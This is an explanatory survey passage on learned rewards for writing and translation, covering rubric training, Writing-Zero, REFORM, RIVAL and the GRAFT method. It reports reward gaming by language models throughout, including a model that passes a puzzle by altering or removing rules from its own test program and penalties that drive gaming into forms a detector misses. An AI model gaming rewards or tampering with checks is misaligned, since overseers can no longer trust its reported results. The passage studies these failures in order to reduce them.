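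Meta's best evidence that the rubrics measure quality is that the gap between human and model scores grows with the quality of the human writing. Human papers led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 when they were among the best written, 0.95 when they were middling and 0.37 when they were among the worst. However, MetaRated the papers' writing with its own language model, Muse Spark, so this check also depends on an LLM's judgment. The study's other two tasks used a more independent human standard. The rubrics for stories came from novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, and those for encyclopedia sections came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had approved as good or excellent.

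### What training on the rubrics changed

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After one round, they learned a second set of rubrics aimed at the trained model's remaining weaknesses, and trained on both sets. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 gave the scores below, on a scale where the original sections always get 10.

| Paper sections | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
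|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round looks like reward gaming. The model overtook the human authors on the rubrics it trained on, but its score fell by a third on the second set of rubrics and did not improve on the third set. The second round returned the score on the second set to its starting level and raised the score on the third set to 9.6, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The gain on the third set is real, since those rubrics never served as a reward, but the same procedure produced all three sets.

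The second set of rubrics is also a poor general measure of expert writing. Most of the models Meta tested, including the untrained Qwen model, scored higher on it than the human authors, and GPT-5.6 reached 11.5. The rubrics evidently penalised the faults of one trained model but not those of other models.

The story task was to continue a novel for about 300 words from the middle of a scene. One round of training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, above every other model tested, but the style also drifted. Meta therefore tried a second reward that multiplied the rubric score by a style factor, the average of 12 feature scores. Each feature, such as sentence length, got full marks if it was within one standard deviation of the human passage, and fewer the further it was outside that range.

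| Story continuations | Human | Untrained | Rubric reward | Rubric and style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The untrained model wrote shorter sentences than the novelists. Training lengthened them until they were more than 1.5 times as long as the novelists' sentences. The judge gave both trained versions 8.2, so the rubric score did not reflect this drift, which a short word-counting program revealed.

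Scores for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues blame a training judge that was too weak to tell good sections from bad. The task may also have been unsuitable for a model of this size. The model received only the article title and section heading, most of the articles were little-read, and a rubric can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

### Thirty-eight human judgements

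Jason Weston, one of the senior researchers, announced the work with "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that this claim rested on few human judgements. People preferred the trained model's paper sections in 16 of 18 blind comparisons with the untrained Qwen model, and its stories in 19 of 20.

Results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of raters and material weakens them as evidence. The raters had all co-written the study, and the 18 sections came from their own papers. They knew the subject, but they also knew which faults the rubrics penalised, such as turning an introduction into a miniature paper. They could probably often guess which version was which, and they may have looked for the improvements that the model had been rewarded for.

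Nobody compared the trained model's writing with the human originals or with that of stronger models. The judgements therefore support the claim that training improved a mid-sized model, but the only evidence that it writes nearly as well as an expert is the rubric score of 9.6. The paper makes more modest claims than the announcement and describes the human evaluation as small and preliminary.

### Gains that human raters confirmed

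The human evidence for using an LLM judge as a reward is better in Chinese creative writing. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge at Alibaba to compare two texts. For each pair, the judge writes principles suited to the task, then a critique, and then scores each text between 0 and 10.

The policy generates a group of texts for the same prompt, and the method picks one of them at random as a temporary reference. A text gets a reward of +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. Because the reference is one of the policy's own texts, the standard rises as the policy's scores rise, and a high score alone does not bring a reward. If nearly all the texts score above the reference or nearly all score below it, the method skips the prompt, since the reference may be an outlier or contain a superficial feature that the judge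 weights too heavily.

The team applied this to a model already trained on example texts. On an in-house test, the model's score from an evaluator trained on human annotations rose from 3.31 to 3.93. Human raters then compared texts from before and after training in 166 cases. They found the new version better in 47, about the same in 106 and worse in 13. Most readers would therefore notice no difference in a typical text, but when the raters did, they usually agreed with the evaluator that the new version was better.

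The comparing judge's advantage over an ordinary preference reward model is less certain. Raters preferred the version trained with the comparing judge in 28 cases and the version trained with the ordinary reward model in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was much larger when the team started from a model that had only been pre-trained. Trained with the ordinary reward model, it soon produced largely unreadable texts and scored 2.83 on the in-house test, compared with 3.84 when trained with the comparing judge.

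Yet the unreadable model scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark that grades writing automatically against criteria. No other model in the study scored higher, including DeepSeek-R1, which scored 8.55. LLM judges can be swayed by text that has no content, so at least a few people need to read a model's outputs before a high score on such a benchmark can be trusted.

Ordinary validation would have led Jia and colleagues to choose the wrong reward. On held-out pairs of creative texts, the ordinary reward model picked the one that people preferred 64.7% of the time, and the comparing judge only 57.5%. But the team changed the training algorithm along with the judge, so the judge's greater resistance to gaming may come from comparing each text with the policy's current output rather than from the written critiques.

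## Finding and repairing a reward's weak spots

The comparing judge in the Chinese writing study scored each text against the policy's current output, so its standard rose as the policy improved. Most learned rewards stay fixed while the policy changes. Correcting their scores afterwards, as MintAdjust does for COMET, can make a ranking fairer, but it doesn't improve the text. Pang and colleagues discuss two ways to intervene earlier. Developers can keep the generator away from text the reward overrates, or correct the reward itself.

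### Four remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy keeps the generator close to its maximum-likelihood starting model by adding a KL penalty or mixing in ordinary training. This discourages exploration, which can be useful when human-written examples are scarce. Pang and colleagues, for example, had few human-written summaries of what several articles agree on but a decent faithfulness classifier, so a generator that explored could find good summaries that nobody had written. The starting model may also have faults, such as giving very short or repetitive translations a high probability. Developers also need a second evaluator to choose the strength of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes an alternative to the KL penalty that steers updates towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

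Another remedy is a discriminator, like the one that prevented near-empty summaries in the 2021 study of news clusters. But this requires alternating between training the generator and training the discriminator, which is difficult for text. Pang and colleagues also expect a discriminator to remove mainly the errors that are easy to identify.

Developers can also collect human ratings of the generator's current output, retrain the reward on them and repeat. This corrects the reward where the generator is exploiting it. In the Sudoku experiment where every rated grid ended in 1, new ratings would soon have covered the other endings. With the mislabelled grids ending in 7, new ratings would have helped only if the raters had stopped making the original mistake. The main obstacle is cost. Translation needs bilingual raters or professional translators, and a project may not be able to pay for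 enough rounds. If the raters are unrepresentative, every round also repeats their bias. Pang and colleagues suggest that written principles, as in Constitutional AI, may help in that case.

The fourth remedy is to learn from existing texts without sampling new ones. This gives the generator fewer chances to find the reward's errors, but also fewer to find good outputs missing from those texts. The remedy isn't completely safe, because methods that learn directly from fixed preference pairs also made Reddit summaries worse when they moved the policy too far.

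### REFORM: searching for answers that the reward misjudges

Human ratings would go further if developers knew which answers to rate. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide a search for its own errors. Their method, REFORM, looks for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high:

1. Train a reward model r on pairs of a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋.
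2. Select the 5% of pairs with the lowest training loss, which earlier work had found to have the most influence on the reward model.
3. Write a new good answer for each selected prompt, one token at a time. A language model trained on the preferences proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the method adds the token t with the lowest value of r(x, yt) − α log π(t | x, y), where y is the answer so far.
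4. Write a new bad answer in the same way, using a language model trained on reversed preferences and choosing the token with the highest value of r(x, yt) + α log π(t | x, y).
5. Keep the good answers that score below y₋ and the bad ones that score above y₊. Add them to the data with the correct order of preference and train a new reward model from scratch.

The term with α keeps the answers fluent. The paper prints a plus sign in step 3, which is probably a mistake because it would favour improbable tokens. Scoring an unfinished answer with a reward model built for complete ones is approximate, but it takes much less computation than completing the answer for every candidate token.

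In one example, a user asked how to attack a bank's computers. The search produced a refusal full of stray capitals and misspellings, including "CybeaR AttaCK" and "IleaGAl". The reward model scored it −1.2, while an answer describing ways to carry out the attack scored 2.1.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two sets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their table lists 4,253 additional pairs for HH-RLHF, 10% of the original data. RRM, a competing method that draws its additional pairs from the existing data, needed eight times the original amount. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and may be due to chance. Retraining from scratch mattered,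 because fine-tuning the old reward model on the new pairs lowered accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, close to guessing.

To test robustness, the researchers had a Llama model pad the preferred answers, misspell or repeat harmful words in them, or write those words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced the new reward model's accuracy less than the original model's or RRM's, although capital letters were an exception.

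These results are more informative about good answers that score too low than about bad answers that score too high. The robustness test altered only preferred answers, and the search clearly beat simpler methods only at finding underrated good answers. Random changes and prompted rewrites already found many overrated bad ones. Overrated answers are the greater danger for reward gaming, since a policy can learn to produce them. The search found more overrated answers when it could choose among ten tokens instead of five, but those answers were less readable.

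Policies trained on the repaired reward did about as well as those trained on the original, or slightly better. Gemini judged how harmful their answers were, and GPT-2, an old language model, measured readability by how predictable the text was. Neither model was part of the reward, but no people rated the answers. The PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether the repaired reward would withstand heavier optimisation.

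REFORM assumes that a search can find the important failures, though Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that it can't find them all. The five-token limit keeps the search close to what the two language models would write, but a policy under strong optimisation can move much further away.

The method also assumes that its automatic labels are right. Gemini and GPT-4 checked how well the new answers kept to their intended class, but the main experiments used the answers without human correction. A garbled refusal may well be better than instructions for a crime, but training on many such pairs could teach the reward model to tolerate garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that a policy won't produce such text if its starting model doesn't, because the KL penalty keeps the two close. The repair therefore depends on that penalty. They suggest combining REFORM with fresh annotation by having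 people label the answers it finds.

### RIVAL: retraining the reward as the translator changes

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward repeatedly, using a stronger translator in place of human raters. The team, at the Chinese video site Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial subtitles into English but had no human translations. They used GPT-4o to produce "strong" translations and Qwen2.5-7B, the model to be improved, to produce "weak" ones, then trained a reward model to tell them apart, which it did with 99.5% accuracy.

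When Qwen was trained against this fixed reward model with GRPO, the reward kept rising, but the translations were worse than those of a model trained to imitate GPT-4o. Some contained text with no counterpart in the source. The gap to the strong translations, as scored by GPT-4o, narrowed at first and then widened again. The reward model had learned from the original Qwen's mistakes, which differed from those Qwen made after training.

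RIVAL treats the reward model r and the translator π as opponents in a game with the objective

min over r, max over π: E[ r(x, π(x)) ] − E[ r(x, yₛ) ]

where π(x) is the translator's output and yₛ is the strong translation. In each round, the current translator first translates a set of source texts. The method discards outputs that are already very similar to the strong translations and trains the reward model to score the strong version above the remaining ones. It also reuses some outputs from earlier rounds, so that the reward model doesn't forget old mistakes. Then the reward model stays fixed while GRPO trains the translator against it, and the next round starts with the translator's new output.

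This resembles a discriminator, except that it provides the whole reward. To make training more stable, a second version of the reward model also predicts the BLEU score a translation would receive against the strong translation. Like other composite translation rewards, this version combines measures with different weaknesses, but it needs no reference once the reward model is trained.

The table shows results for Chinese-to-English translation. GPT-4o graded the subtitles from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style, and the table gives the average. The last two columns give BLEU scores on WMT texts for the reward with and without BLEU prediction.

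| Model | Subtitles, GPT-4o | Subtitles, CometKiwi | WMT, without BLEU prediction | WMT, with BLEU prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Imitation of strong translations | 3.46 | 65.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.2 | 28.3 | 29.5 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.3 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.5 | 26.7 | 33.4 |

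Subtitle translation improved clearly in the second round. In the third, the GPT-4o score fell while CometKiwi rose slightly, so updating the reward did not reliably prevent a decline. Li and colleagues suspect that the space of possible translations is too large for comparisons alone to guide training reliably. On the WMT texts, BLEU prediction reversed the downward trend, though BLEU is no longer an independent measure there. CometKiwi, which was not part of the reward, rose in every round on these texts, with or without BLEU prediction.

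On subtitles, GPT-4o was far from an independent grader, because it also wrote the reference used for grading and the translations that the reward model learned to favour. Its own translations scored a nearly perfect 4.00. Three people outside the study also rated subtitle translations, and their average scores agreed closely with GPT-4o's. This supports the grades, but the check was small, and people may also prefer GPT-4o's style.

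RIVAL assumes that the strong translation is always better than the current output. This is reasonable at first, but the labels become unreliable as the translator catches up. Human references don't solve the problem, since the WMT raters often ranked machine translations above them. If the reward model can no longer learn from differences in quality, it may learn from differences in style instead.

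The method also takes a lot of compute, because every round retrains a reward model with 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the translator. The translator lost some of its other abilities too. After three rounds on Chinese and English with BLEU prediction, its English-to-German BLEU score had fallen from 27.2 to 25.3, although imitation lowered it further, to 22.2.

### How a penalty can teach undetected gaming

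Developers can write a program to detect the forms of gaming they already know about, and subtract a penalty from the reward when it finds one. This works if the detector catches nearly every case. Otherwise, the penalty encourages the forms the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model that answers questions such as "What color is a banana?". A correct answer earns 1 point, and each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" wrongly earns another 0.1. The detector recognises all of these words except "indeed".

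Suppose the model writes eight correct answers: six contain "actually", one contains "indeed" and one contains neither. The average reward is 1.0875, so the answer with "indeed" is only 0.0125 above it, and GRPO hardly reinforces it. Now suppose a penalty has eliminated "actually", leaving seven plain answers and one with "indeed". The average is 1.0125, and the answer with "indeed" is 0.0875 above it. Because the rewards have the same standard deviation in both groups, GRPO now reinforces "indeed" seven times as strongly. In the experiment, the model trained with a penalty learned to write "indeed" consistently.

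The detector then reports no gaming. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful early in training may miss the gaming that develops later. Similarly, the penalty on copied sentences in question answering led the model to switch to empty sentences and refusals.

### GRAFT: confining gaming to removable parameters

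Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the detector to decide which parameters an answer may update. They freeze the original network and add two small groups of neurons to every layer. One group, called RETAIN, is meant to learn the task, and the other, FORGET, is meant to learn the gaming. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers prompts with both groups switched on, and each answer receives its ordinary reward, with no penalty for gaming.
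2. The detector flags some of the answers.
3. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of the unflagged answers to the same prompt.
4. Unflagged answers update both groups. Flagged answers update only FORGET, with double strength.
5. The model also practises with FORGET switched off, on "anchor" tasks that ideally offer no opportunity for gaming.

After training, the developer deletes FORGET. The doubling in step 4 makes up for the missing update to RETAIN. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged answers less than others, and the detector would again act as a hidden penalty. Without the anchor tasks, the model would never train in the form in which people will use it.

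Ward and colleagues first tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with a number puzzle. The model has to combine given integers into a target number and return both its solution and a program that tests it. It earns the reward if the solution passes the test, so it can cheat by changing the test. Such cheating is closer to reward tampering than to reward gaming. The detector recognised only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes.

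With a penalty, the model stopped using this trick but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of its answers, and the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the detector would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers deleted FORGET, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. A model with the same added neurons but no special treatment of flagged answers cheated in roughly 22% of answers after the same deletion.

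When cheating was possible on only half the puzzles, a simpler method did as well as GRAFT. This method puts an instruction to cheat in the training prompts and removes it afterwards, so that the model learns to associate cheating with the instruction.

The other reinforcement learning tests used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six small text tasks. In one, the reward overrated flattering words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", but the detector flagged only answers that contained "beautiful". In another, the model could copy a list of numbers instead of sorting it. When flagged answers were penalised or discarded, the models still gamed their rewards, almost entirely in ways the detector missed. GRAFT reduced gaming more than any other method tested, but its task scores were often lower than those from penalising flagged answers. The GRAFT runs also included such a penalty,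 because the researchers found no suitable anchor tasks and used the original tasks instead.

Deleting FORGET can also remove gaming that the detector never flagged. One reason, as in the banana example, is that a model already earning the extra reward in a detectable way gains little more from an undetected way, so it may never learn the undetected one. This can't explain every case, because some of the small models used undetected gaming throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest, with limited evidence, that what FORGET learns from flagged answers also makes similar unflagged ones more likely, which leaves less for RETAIN to learn.

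GRAFT therefore assumes that the detector catches enough gaming and that the undetected forms resemble the detected ones. Even when the detector flagged only a tenth of the cases it could recognise, GRAFT often still reduced gaming considerably. But the result also depends on which kinds of gaming the detector can recognise. In an addition task, the detector looked for "indeed", which most of the gamed answers contained before training. When it looked for the other three words instead, the trained model still gamed the reward about 60% of the time. GRAFT also fails if the model stops producing honest answers, because RETAIN then has nothing to learn from. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where a penalty did slightly better.

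Of the three methods, GRAFT was evaluated most independently, because in the reinforcement learning experiments a program could count both correct answers and undetected gaming. But Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail, their detectors followed simple rules, and none of the rewards was a learned metric of text quality. Some existing checks, such as language classifiers and programs that find copied passages, could serve as detectors for translation and question answering, but it is not yet known whether GRAFT works with them.

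Unidentified forms of gaming are harder to deal with, because there are no examples to build a detector from. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to suppress gaming without labelled examples by giving one group of parameters an initial bias towards it. This suppressed about 63% of the gaming, whereas methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.
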